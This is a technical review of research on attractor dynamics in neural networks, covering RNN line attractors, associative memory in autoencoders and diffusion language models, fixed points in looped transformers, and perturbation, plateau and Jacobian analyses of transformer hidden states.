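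The eigenvalues show how long the network retains a disturbance in each direction. A disturbance in a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks to 37 per cent of its size after 1/|ln|λ|| tokens. This time constant was about 1,000 tokens for the slowest direction, which runs along the curve, about 100 for the next two, and shorter for all the others. Over the length of an average Yelp review, about 175 words, a disturbance along the curve keeps about 84 per cent of its size, while one in either of the next two directions keeps only about 17 per cent.

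Some information in a network's state is useful even though it soon decays. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) trained a network on an artificial task in which "extremely" affected only the next word and "not" affected the next four, so the network had to retain "not" for a few words and then discard it. The network again had a line of fixed points, and it also had fast-decaying directions associated with each modifier.

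*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes a general pattern from earlier work in which the attractors for N categories form a simplex of N − 1 dimensions. This is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

A line attractor makes it harder to test for basins. The state returns to the line after a disturbance pushes it off, but if the disturbance pushes it along the line, it stays roughly where it landed and the output shifts accordingly. "Positive" and "negative" are two sides of a threshold in the output layer, and nothing pulls the state away from that threshold. A researcher who disturbed such a network in random directions would see nearly every disturbance fade, and might wrongly conclude that each answer had its own basin. A test for basins therefore has to push the state towards the rival answer.

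### Images and texts as attractors

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, so researchers can feed its output back in and apply the same map repeatedly. In *Overparameterized neural networks implement associative memory* (2020), Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler studied autoencoders with many more parameters than they needed to fit their training images. The training objective requires only that each image be a fixed point, not that similar images move towards it.

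The images became attractors anyway. For a network that stored 500 small ImageNet photographs, Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked that the eigenvalues of the Jacobian were below 1 in absolute value at every stored image. They also started the network from corrupted images, and applying it repeatedly led back to stored photographs. The second test matters because the eigenvalues only describe how the network responds to tiny disturbances, so an attractor could pass the first test and still have a very small basin. They also proved that when a network is trained on a single example, that example becomes an attractor.

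Language diffusion models offer a similar opportunity with text. They start from random tokens and revise the whole passage over many steps, instead of adding one token at a time. The weights stay the same at every step, but the update also depends on how much noise should remain. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026), Pham, Zaki and colleagues trained 162 such models in three sizes, the smallest with about 24 million parameters. The training sets ranged from 0.01 to 100 per cent of a text collection called LM1B.

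To test a model, they replaced some of the tokens in a passage with random ones, ran the revision process, and counted how many of the original tokens came back. Each test used 5,000 passages from the model's training set and 5,000 unseen passages. Models trained on little data restored their training passages almost perfectly but failed on the unseen ones. With more data, recovery of the training passages fell and recovery of the unseen passages rose, until the two rates were the same. Larger models needed more data to reach that point.

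Pham and colleagues describe this as basins shrinking around the training texts and growing around the unseen ones. They acknowledge that recovering unseen text doesn't prove a basin exists, because correct prediction from the surrounding words would give the same result. They defend the term by noting that the model leaves an intact unseen passage unchanged when it always takes the most probable token. They also found that when the model didn't restore a replaced word, it had usually chosen another valid one. They suggest that the attractor has flat directions, along which different wordings of a sentence lie. This would resemble the line attractor, where a displacement along the line also persists. Confirming it would require a way to judge which sentences are equivalent, which Pham and colleagues leave to future work.

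Pham and colleagues measured basins more directly in a much simpler network of 250 on/off units. They trained each unit to predict its own value from the values of the others, which is close to how the language models learn. The connections were not symmetric, so Hopfield's energy argument does not apply to this network. Starting from a stored pattern, they flipped a fraction ρ of the units, ran the network to a fixed point and measured the overlap between the result and the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They defined the basin's size as the largest ρ at which the average overlap stayed above 0.99.

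The size of a basin depends on the margin κ, which is how strongly the other units support each unit's correct value, relative to the typical variation in its input. Flipping a fraction ρ adds noise of about 2√ρ, so a pattern should survive as long as

κ > 2√ρ

A margin of 0.8, for example, should tolerate 16 per cent of the units being wrong. The measured basins were larger than this estimate for every number of stored patterns tested, but shrank as that number grew. The experiment reproduces earlier results and shows that learning to predict each part from the rest can create real basins without an energy function. It is not yet known whether the same thing happens in the language models.

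### Language models that loop

The idea of looping in depth is older than current language models. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) lists deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, among the early examples. A deep equilibrium model has one block f in place of a stack of layers, and its output is a state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

where x is the input. A numerical solver looks for this state, so the model has no set number of layers. The design makes a fixed point the goal of the computation, but it doesn't by itself make that point an attractor, because a solver can also land on an unstable one.

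Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model without requiring it to reach a fixed point. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the prompt into a set of vectors e, a block of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two final layers produce the next-token probabilities. The loop follows the rule

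s_i = R(e, s_(i−1))

and starts from random numbers. Training used a random number of loops, averaging about 32, at which point the model has an effective depth of 132 layers.

The random start and the repeated use of e both encourage convergence. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) explains that, in a model of the same design, they push the block towards a fixed point that depends on the prompt, rather than a procedure that works only for a set number of steps. Without e, the state can drift away from the prompt.

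Geiping and colleagues then ran Huginn for 128 loops and followed the hidden states of individual tokens. Many states converged, while others moved in orbits, including the state for "3" in a mathematics problem about a 3-egg omelette. The state for "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction, which the researchers suggest could help the model count its loops. They saw the same patterns when they restarted the model from different random states. These are only a few examples, so they show that all three behaviors occur but give little indication of how often.

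If every starting state leads to the same end for a given prompt, the prompt has one basin and no boundary. Attraction would then explain why the random start does not affect the answer, but not why the model prefers that answer to another, since there is no rival basin for the state to fall into. Rewording a question changes e, and therefore the map, so two wordings can each have a stable fixed point and still give conflicting answers.

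### How often looped models settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) checked convergence more systematically by running four models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary model that other researchers had converted into a looped one.

| Model | Parameters | Typical loops in training | Re-uses the prompt at every loop | Reaches a fixed point |
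|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae | 770 million | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 4 | No | No |

Orbits and drifts were very rare. Across the GSM8K test set, about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14 per cent when Blayney and colleagues added the long instructions that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of orbits. Even then, only 2.81 per cent of the problems contained such a token. Retrofitted Llama had almost no such tokens.

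These rates depend on a loose definition of settling. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its final state in at least 90 per cent of the loops, so a small orbit could also count. Blayney and colleagues chose these thresholds by looking at the trajectories. They warn that the exact percentages change with the thresholds, though orbits and drifts stayed rare under the other settings they tried.

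Tokens also settle at different times, which an average over a whole prompt would hide. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that in Huginn a later token can converge before an earlier one, and that the number of loops a token needs is only weakly related to its position (rank correlation 0.14).

Blayney and colleagues prove that once a repeated block of layers reaches a fixed point, each layer in the block has its own fixed point, and these can all be different. After the loop has converged, the state can therefore still change from one layer to the next, though at any given layer it is the same on every pass. A change between layers is therefore not evidence against convergence of the loop.

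Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer models with random, untrained weights. Most designs settled to a fixed point when they received the prompt again at every loop, but none did when they received it only at the start. The architecture alone can therefore produce a fixed point before the network has learned anything, so finding one in a trained model is weak evidence that the model stores an answer there.

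They also varied stability directly in Parcae models with 140 million parameters. Each version had a fixed ρ, the number that multiplies the old state when it is carried into the next loop. All versions trained with at most 16 loops. At ρ = 0.25, the model still predicted text well when it ran for more than 16 loops. At ρ = 1, its hidden states kept growing and its predictions got worse past 16 loops. This experiment is more convincing than the comparison between the four models, because those models differ in many other ways.

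Ouro works without reaching a fixed point for the four loops used in training, but its performance falls if it runs for longer. Stability seems to help a looped model use extra computation, but a correct answer does not require it. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

### Settling on a wrong answer

The clearest evidence about wrong answers comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small looped network for solving puzzles, with about 27 million parameters. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied a version trained on variations of 1,000 very hard sudokus from the Sudoku-Extreme benchmark. This version solved 55.0 per cent of the test puzzles.

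HRM passes its hidden state through the same module repeatedly and can read out a complete answer after each pass. To save computation, its training method calculates the effect of weight changes through only one pass. The justification for this shortcut assumes that the state stops changing once the model has found the solution, which would make the solution a fixed point.

That assumption held on the hard puzzles, where later passes did not change the right answer once HRM had found it. Ren and Liu then gave it easy puzzles, made by blanking out one row or even one cell of a completed sudoku. HRM kept the correct answer on only about 75 per cent of them. In the other cases, it often solved the puzzle early and then changed the solution to a wrong one, and it sometimes gave a wrong answer at every pass to a puzzle with one empty cell.

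Ren and Liu attribute this to the training data, which contained no nearly solved puzzles. When they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on hard puzzles rose to 59.9 per cent. The model therefore had to learn to keep a correct answer stable, and at first it had learned this only for puzzles like those it trained on.

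HRM could also get stuck on wrong answers. Its average error over many puzzles fell smoothly with each pass, but on a single hard puzzle the error typically dropped to a plateau, stayed there for many passes, and then either fell suddenly to zero or improved no further. Ren and Liu plotted the hidden states and sorted the runs by eye into four types. Some runs reached the right answer quickly, and others lingered in one place before jumping to it. Some failed runs wandered or oscillated, and others converged on a state that gave a wrong answer. Ren and Liu do not give the frequency of each type.

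For one puzzle in which the state had lingered and then jumped, Ren and Liu also started HRM from many hidden states on a two-dimensional plane. States closer to the correct point reached it within one or two passes. The others moved towards the wrong point and stayed there for many passes or for good. A clear line separated the two regions. This is much stronger evidence than a cluster of wrong answers, because Ren and Liu chose the starting states and kept the puzzle the same.

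To explain the wrong point, Ren and Liu scored answers by counting the repeated digits in each row, column and box, so a legal sudoku scores zero. The wrong point was a shallow local minimum of this score, which rose slightly on the way to the right answer before falling to zero. A wrong answer with only a few conflicts can therefore hold the state in place. Ren and Liu caution that this does not show that HRM works by minimising the score.

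Some of these wrong points may not be attractors in the strict sense. HRM's updates involve no randomness, so a state inside a true basin can never leave it. If a run lingers near a wrong answer and later jumps to the right one, the wrong answer must be a slow point, a saddle, or something else that holds the state only temporarily. Only the runs that never escape could have reached a wrong attractor, and even those might have escaped with more steps. Sussillo and Barak's method could help settle the question, because the Jacobian at the wrong point would show whether it has a repelling direction.

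Another limitation is that the plane covers only two dimensions of a much larger space. Ren and Liu report that disturbing the hidden state in arbitrary directions usually made HRM behave unstably, so the basins may be wide within the plane but narrow in other directions.

Ren and Liu used their account to improve the model. They gave it nine relabelled versions of each puzzle, with the digits swapped consistently, and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 per cent. Voting alone among ten copies of the model saved at different stages of training raised accuracy from 55.0 to 64.2 per cent. With both kinds of voting and the easier training puzzles, accuracy reached 96.9 per cent. One would expect these gains if different attempts fall into different basins, but voting can improve any model whose errors vary between attempts, so the gains add little to the evidence for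 wrong attractors.

On 30 × 30 mazes, Ren and Liu again found misleading points that competed with the correct one, though they were rarer than in sudoku. In most of the maze failures, the state did not settle.

Later work explicitly aims to train networks so that correct answers are attractors. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stable states that give wrong solutions "spurious fixed points", and proposes a method meant to make imperfect states near the correct solution move towards it. Extra computation helps only if the network corrects its errors as it runs. If the network has a wrong attractor, running it for longer makes the wrong answer more stable.

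### From looped models to ordinary transformers

Trained networks can therefore use attractors to compute, and a network can settle stably on a wrong answer as well as a right one. Retrofitted Llama began as an ordinary transformer, but we can infer little from its convergence about the original Llama or other ordinary transformers. The researchers who converted it made the prompt re-enter at every loop and trained the model to work with many loops, and re-entry alone is enough to make most untrained networks settle.

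Similarities in how looped models and ordinary transformers process text do not show that both have attractors. Blayney and colleagues compared how widely attention draws on earlier tokens at each stage of a pass, and found that one loop often follows the same sequence of stages as a whole ordinary transformer. Retrofitted Llama and Parcae both settle and resemble ordinary models, but Ouro closely matches the Llama family without ever reaching a fixed point, and Huginn settles although its stages match no ordinary model in the comparison. A transformer could go through the same stages without its hidden states converging.

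## Perturbing and blending hidden states in trained transformers

Researchers cannot run an ordinary transformer until it settles, but they can alter a hidden state partway through and see how the remaining layers respond.

Experiments since 2024 have found that in many language models, small changes to a hidden state barely affect the output, while larger ones switch it abruptly. Attractor basins would produce this pattern, but it is less clear that they cause it, because several simpler mechanisms can also limit the effect of a small change.

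### Blending two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran a model on two prompts and recorded the hidden state at the last position of each, just after the first layer. Call these states A and B. They then ran the first prompt again, replaced A with the blend

A + α(B − A)

and let the remaining layers run as usual. An α of 0 leaves A unchanged, 0.5 gives the midpoint and 1 gives B. They tried 50 evenly spaced values of α. For each one, they measured how far the state after the last layer had moved from where it ended in the undisturbed run.

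One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". The most probable next tokens were "quiet" and "a", respectively. In Qwen2-0.5B, the final state barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed for the rest of the blend. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus or stable regions.

The map tanh(2x) produces a similar curve. With A = −0.5 and B = 0.5, applying the map four times to each blend puts 89 per cent of the total change in the output between α = 0.4 and α = 0.6. Applying it once puts 26 per cent there, compared with 20 per cent for a straight line. But applying the steeper map tanh(20x) just once puts 96 per cent there. A plateau in the output is therefore weak evidence of attraction, because a single steep step can produce one without repeated applications.

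A straight blend also changes the length of the state. If A and B are perpendicular and equally long, the midpoint is 29 per cent shorter than either. Some researchers avoid this by rotating the state towards its target at a fixed length and report the size of the disturbance as an angle.

### Real states and random ones

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early hidden states in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The states came from ten-token snippets of web text. When they rotated a real state in a random direction, the next-token probabilities barely changed until about 40 degrees. This is a large disturbance, because it moves the state by 68 per cent of its own length.

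They then started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real states, so the numbers had the same averages and varied together in the same way. The output began to change at once. The plateaus therefore depend on something about real states beyond their mean and covariance.

Another of their results has held up less well. Pushing a real state towards another real state changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random one, which suggested that the network is especially sensitive to meaningful directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from a state x to a target y is y − x, so a push along it also removes part of x. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated states, in a test on about 2 million tokens, real and random directions had almost the same effect.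 Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report saying that this flaw may largely explain the earlier result. The flaw affects the comparison between real and random starting states less, because both kinds of state received the same kind of push.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) investigated what random states lack. It built artificial states using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a few components from a large learned dictionary. The most careful version matched real states in how often the components occur and how similar their directions are. After 1,000 perturbations from each kind of starting state, the real states still had the flattest plateaus. Combining plausible components is evidently not enough to reproduce this behavior, but the experiment doesn't identify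 the missing property.

### The effect of training and size

Janiak and colleagues then blended 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using five Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The larger models had sharper jumps. In the OLMo models, the curves were nearly straight before training and steepened during it, though the steepening levelled off earlier in the smaller model. This held for the steepest slope of each individual curve, so it did not come from averaging jumps that happened to line up.

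These plateaus therefore result from training, unlike the fixed points of looped networks, which often appear with random weights. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Later experiments that rotated states did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the method or the model version.

The regions are also large. During a blend in Qwen2-0.5B that crossed a single jump, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates changed sign, so a region covers many of the small patches within which a network acts as one linear function.

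Pairs of similar prompts gave a different curve, such as the almost straight line between "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that the two states probably share a region, since there is no jump between them. But they plotted each distance as a fraction of its value at α = 1, so every curve rises from 0 to 1 even if the total change is tiny. A straight line could mean either that both states lie on one plateau or that there is no plateau. Janiak and colleagues read the straight lines from untrained models in the second way. The absolute size of the change would help distinguish these cases.

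The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. In that case, two wordings of the same question could fall in different regions and still lead to the same answer.

It's also unclear whether a region corresponds to an answer. The jump between "very" and "in" separates two grammatical contexts, which require different next words regardless of what information the model has stored about the house. Blending two prompts doesn't test whether the hidden states for different prompts that require the same fact converge.

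### Where the plateaus come from

Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 traced the plateaus to a particular part of the network. The researchers blended prompts that differed only in the last token, and recorded the state x after each later layer. They compared it with a and b, the states that the two original prompts produce at the same layer, by computing

d = |x − a| / (|x − a| + |x − b|)

This number is 0 at a and 1 at b. With each additional layer, the plateaus became flatter and the jump between them sharper. The number of layers between the blend and the recording mattered most, although early layers sharpened the jump somewhat more than late ones. Consistent with this, Janiak and colleagues found that blending after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first gave smoother curves that still jumped.

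The researchers then froze one type of component at a time by fixing its output at the average over the whole blend. Freezing the attention steps had little effect, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* and also attributed the effect mainly to the MLPs.

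Plateaus can exist without LayerNorm, the step that rescales a state before each attention step and MLP. LayerNorm was another possible cause because it discards changes in length, but a version of GPT-2 Large without it gave almost identical curves. That version was an ordinary GPT-2 Large given further training without LayerNorm, so it may have kept behavior it learned with LayerNorm. The result doesn't rule out that LayerNorm contributes to plateaus in ordinary models.

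Attraction over a finite number of layers should produce this gradual sharpening, but the plateaus could also flatten because the network pulls different prompts apart without drawing nearby states together. Suppose x is 1 unit from a and 4 units from b, so d is 0.2. If a and b then move apart until x is 1 unit from a and 19 from b, d falls to 0.05 although x is no closer to a. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to report the distance to a separately, relative to the length of the state.

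### Noise correction

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. It starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as its language or grammatical tense, and each one has its own direction in the space of hidden states. With so many features, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so every active feature adds a little noise to others. To compute with these features, the network has to suppress the noise while keeping the signal.

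On this theory, a random push has little effect because it spreads over thousands of features and leaves each one below the threshold at which the network responds. A push along a single feature should cross that threshold at a smaller size than a push along a mixture of features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated an early hidden state towards a chosen direction and measured how far the state near the end of the network moved, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less responsive direction could cause.

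They measured this angle for each direction alone (α₁ and α₂) and then for mixtures of the two. A mixing angle φ gives the proportions, from 0 degrees for only one direction to 90 degrees for only the other. They then found the exponent p that best fitted

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

where α is the plateau-breaking angle of the mixture. The equation describes a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse when p is 2 and becomes more like a rectangle as p increases. At p = 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction does, after adjusting for how sensitive the network is to each. Above 2, the mixture needs a larger push.

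| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder components | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

A contrastive direction is the average difference between the states for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The MELBO method searches for directions that strongly affect later layers. The other three types are controls, and the random differences are the strictest because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed them the same way as the contrastive directions but from prompts with no concept in common.

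Contrastive directions also gave values of p above 2 in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone. With a p of 2.3, the push is 5 per cent larger, and no p could make it more than 41 per cent larger. The true effect may be stronger, since contrastive directions only approximate the network's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell when the directions deviated slightly from those features. However, a high p is not enough to identify a feature, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's preliminary searches for high-p directions also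 found some that did not behave like features.

The exponent describes the shape of a plateau's edge. It contains no information about whether a disturbed state returns, so it isn't evidence against attractors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could reflect broad basins of attraction, or a tendency for states to return to a lower-dimensional surface where normal states lie.

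Noise correction could be a form of attraction in which each feature is drawn back to its "on" or "off" value. But this would fit poorly with the idea of one basin per answer. Even twenty such features would have more than a million stable combinations, and the network could settle on different ones for two wordings of the same question.

### Whether disturbed states return

Fernando and Guitchounts disturbed the hidden state itself in Llama 3.1 8B and followed what happened to it. They reduced the states to the two dimensions in which they varied most and laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over that plane. They turned each point back into a full hidden state, inserted it at a chosen layer and tracked its path. States inserted at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back towards the undisturbed path. Those inserted at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those inserted at layer 31 recovered even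 less. Fernando and Guitchounts compare this behavior to a "pseudo-attractor".

The poor recovery from layer 31 is unsurprising, because almost no layers remained. The recovery from the middle layers is more interesting, but the disturbed runs all used the same prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." One prompt is not enough to tell whether a state returns to something specific to that prompt or to a path that most text follows. The plane also covers only two of the 4,096 dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large displacements may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

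A state can also appear to recover for a simpler reason, which is that its length tends to grow from layer to layer. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that this growth is to be expected unless the layers' outputs systematically oppose what is already in the residual stream. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured growth of about 4.5 per cent per layer through most of GPT2-XL, which multiplies the state's length by almost 5 between layers 5 and 41.

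A push of fixed size therefore shrinks relative to the state. A push that moves a state sideways by half the state's length turns it by 27 degrees. If the state then grows fivefold along its original direction, the angle falls to 6 degrees, although no layer has corrected the push. Because of normalisation, the push also affects later layers less. However, Heimersheim and Turner found that the state's length falls in some layers of certain models.

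*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) helps to separate dilution from removal. The researchers added a vector for a concept to hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B. Over the following layers, the disturbed state turned back towards the direction of the undisturbed one, as dilution would predict. But the component of the disturbance along the added vector also shrank in absolute terms, which dilution cannot cause. Later layers must have removed some of it or rotated it into other directions.

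Even then, attention had carried information about the disturbance to the end of the prompt. When asked which of ten sentences contained the added vector, the model picked the right one up to 88 per cent of the time for additions in early layers, compared with 10 per cent by chance. A state can therefore recover at one position after its disturbance has already affected the output through another position.

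The removal may have a more ordinary cause than attraction. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families, including Llama 3. The cosine similarity between adjacent outputs averaged about −0.2 in these models, where 0 means no relation and −1 means exact opposition. The pattern developed during training, and the cancellation grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. If a push resembles such an output, the next layer could cancel part of it without any basin. But they found no such cancellation in GPT-2 or Phi, which both have plateaus, so plateaus don't require cancellation.

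A disturbance can also fade because later layers barely transmit it. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) estimates that only about seven directions carry small disturbances all the way through Llama 3.1 8B.

Growth of the residual stream explains plateaus poorly, though it is a serious objection to claims that perturbed states return. Growth alone would dilute small and large pushes in the same proportion, so the curve for a blend would stay straight. The experiment with frozen MLPs is stronger evidence against this explanation, because the plateaus disappear even though the frozen MLPs still add their average output to the residual stream.

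### Barriers between natural states

Finlayson and colleagues make the most direct claim that hidden states occupy attracting basins. They rotated from one natural state to another, passed each intermediate state through a few layers, and measured how far the result moved for each small step of rotation, which they call the speed. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the speed was low near both natural states and peaked between them, forming a barrier.

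Pairs of artificial states did not have these barriers and shared one slow region. Finlayson and colleagues made some artificial states by drawing random states with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, and others by shuffling the numbers among natural states. Barrier height distinguished natural from artificial pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model and the type of artificial state. The speed around a state after a single layer did not distinguish them, so the separation builds up over several layers.

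A speed peak means that the layers push apart states on either side of it. Low speed is harder to interpret because Finlayson and colleagues compare speeds between regions. A slow region may still push states apart, just less than its surroundings do.

To look for movement, Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial states and tracked changes in their length. Natural states grew moderately from layer to layer, while artificial states often shrank. Shrinking is unusual because it requires a layer to add something that opposes the existing state. After more layers, the artificial states grew at nearly the natural rate, and Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the layers had moved them into more natural regions. This is plausible, but states in very different places can grow at the same rate.

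This result suggests that norm growth might also explain part of the difference Heimersheim and Mendel found between real and random states. A push of fixed size would become smaller relative to a natural state that grows, but not relative to an artificial state that shrinks. However, Heimersheim and Mendel used an older model, and Finlayson and colleagues did not test this explanation.

To find out whether the slow regions matter for behavior, Finlayson and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B continue English text in Chinese. They added the average difference between Chinese and English states to the hidden state. With the best fixed strength, the most probable next token was Chinese at 68.1 per cent of 10,000 positions in Wikipedia articles. This rose to 69.1 per cent when they adjusted the strength for each state to move it to the slowest point on the Chinese side. On other web text,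 the same change raised the figure from 74.8 to 77.9 per cent. The slow points are useful targets, but most of the effect comes from the direction of the added vector.

Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledged that their results might show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution", an objection that applies to all the comparisons with artificial states. Training adjusts how a network responds to the states that text produces, and nothing requires its response to other states to be stable. On this view, plateaus are real but reflect ordinary robustness to small changes around familiar inputs.

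The objection applies to the boundaries too. The midpoint between the states for "very" and "in" may be a state that no text produces. If the states for real prompts stay far from these boundaries, the boundaries cannot explain why some answers are unstable. Supporters of that explanation need to show that the states for questions with unstable answers lie closer to a boundary than the states for questions with stable answers.

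Finlayson and colleagues sampled their natural states from unrelated documents. They expect more complicated results for very similar states, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts. Rewording a question can produce states this similar, so the clean barriers between unrelated texts may not exist between different wordings of the same question.

### How the results fare on the four tests

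The boundary test has the best support. Blended hidden states jump between plateaus, the jump sharpens over the layers, and the layers push apart states on either side of a boundary. In GPT-2 Large, the MLPs are also most sensitive to small changes at the jump. However, these boundaries separate next-word predictions or unrelated texts, and none of the experiments located one between two rival answers to the same question.

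The evidence only partly meets the return test. In many models, the output recovers from small disturbances, and in Llama 3.1 8B the hidden state moves back in the few dimensions researchers have tracked. These studies have not shown that the whole disturbance shrinks for reasons other than residual stream growth or cancellation between adjacent layers.

Evidence that hidden states converge from different starting points is weaker. Fernando and Guitchounts found that displaced states approached a common path, but they showed this for a single prompt. Finlayson and colleagues found that artificial states converged in their rate of growth. None of these experiments examined differently worded questions with the same answer.

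The remaining test, whether basins predict answers better than output confidence does, has not been done. High confidence could create the appearance of a plateau, because a token that scores far above the others still ranks first after a moderate disturbance. One way to separate the two would be to take questions that a model answers with equal confidence, measure the width of the plateau around each hidden state, and check whether wider plateaus go with more consistent answers when the questions are reworded.

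## Measuring expansion and contraction from layer to layer

Blending experiments move a hidden state in one direction at a time, but a state made of 4,096 numbers can move in many directions. The Jacobian describes how a layer responds to a small disturbance in any of them. Researchers have computed it for every layer of several language models. The results are easy to misread because a matrix whose eigenvalues are all small can still magnify a disturbance.

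### Eigenvalues, singular values and Lyapunov exponents

Suppose that a layer has the Jacobian

A = [[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]]

Eigenvalues describe how disturbances grow or shrink in the long run, but they can be badly misleading about the first few steps. For example, the matrix that turns a disturbance (x, y) into (0.5x + 5y, 0.5y) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so disturbances eventually shrink by about half at each step. But its first step turns (0, 1) into (5, 0.5), which is about five times as long. Over six steps with the same matrix, the length is 5.02, 5.01, 3.75, 2.50, 1.56 and 0.94, so the disturbance needs all six to become smaller than it was at the start.

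When the layers differ, eigenvalues may not describe long-run behavior either. The transpose of A, written Aᵀ, also has two eigenvalues of 0.5. A network that alternates between Aᵀ and A applies AAᵀ once every two layers, and AAᵀ has an eigenvalue of about 25.5. Over ten layers, a disturbance along the corresponding eigenvector grows by a factor of about 11 million, although no layer has an eigenvalue above 0.5. Eigenvalues below 1 at every layer therefore do not prove that an ordinary transformer shrinks disturbances.

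The largest and smallest singular values of a matrix are the greatest and least factors by which applying it once can multiply the length of a disturbance. The singular values of A, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, are about 5.05 and 0.05. If the largest singular value is below 1 at every layer, all small disturbances shrink at each one.

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and its singular values are then the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A is non-normal because the 5 in its corner adds five times the second coordinate to the first.

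A finite-time Lyapunov exponent turns the stretching over several layers into an average rate. If σ is the largest singular value of the product of n layers' Jacobians, the exponent is

λ = (1/n) ln σ

A positive exponent means that some small disturbance has grown by layer n, and a negative one means that every small disturbance has shrunk. The exponent depends on n. Applying A repeatedly gives 1.62 over one step and −0.23 over ten, and the exponent approaches −0.69 as the number of steps grows. A transformer has only a few dozen layers, so the long-run value may never be relevant.

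### Exact Jacobians of three language models

In May 2026, Fernando and Guitchounts published exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For OLMo, they also analysed an untrained version and a partly trained version.

Every layer had some eigenvalues above 1 in absolute value. In the middle layers of Llama, they made up 17 to 30 per cent of the total. Fernando and Guitchounts took the eigenvalues from the average of the 1,000 Jacobians, but averaging cannot produce expansion from matrices that all contract, so each layer must expand some disturbances on at least some texts. At least for plain distances, this contradicts Chytas and Singh's conjecture that layers act as contractions. Some of the expansion might disappear if distances were measured relative to the growing length of the states.

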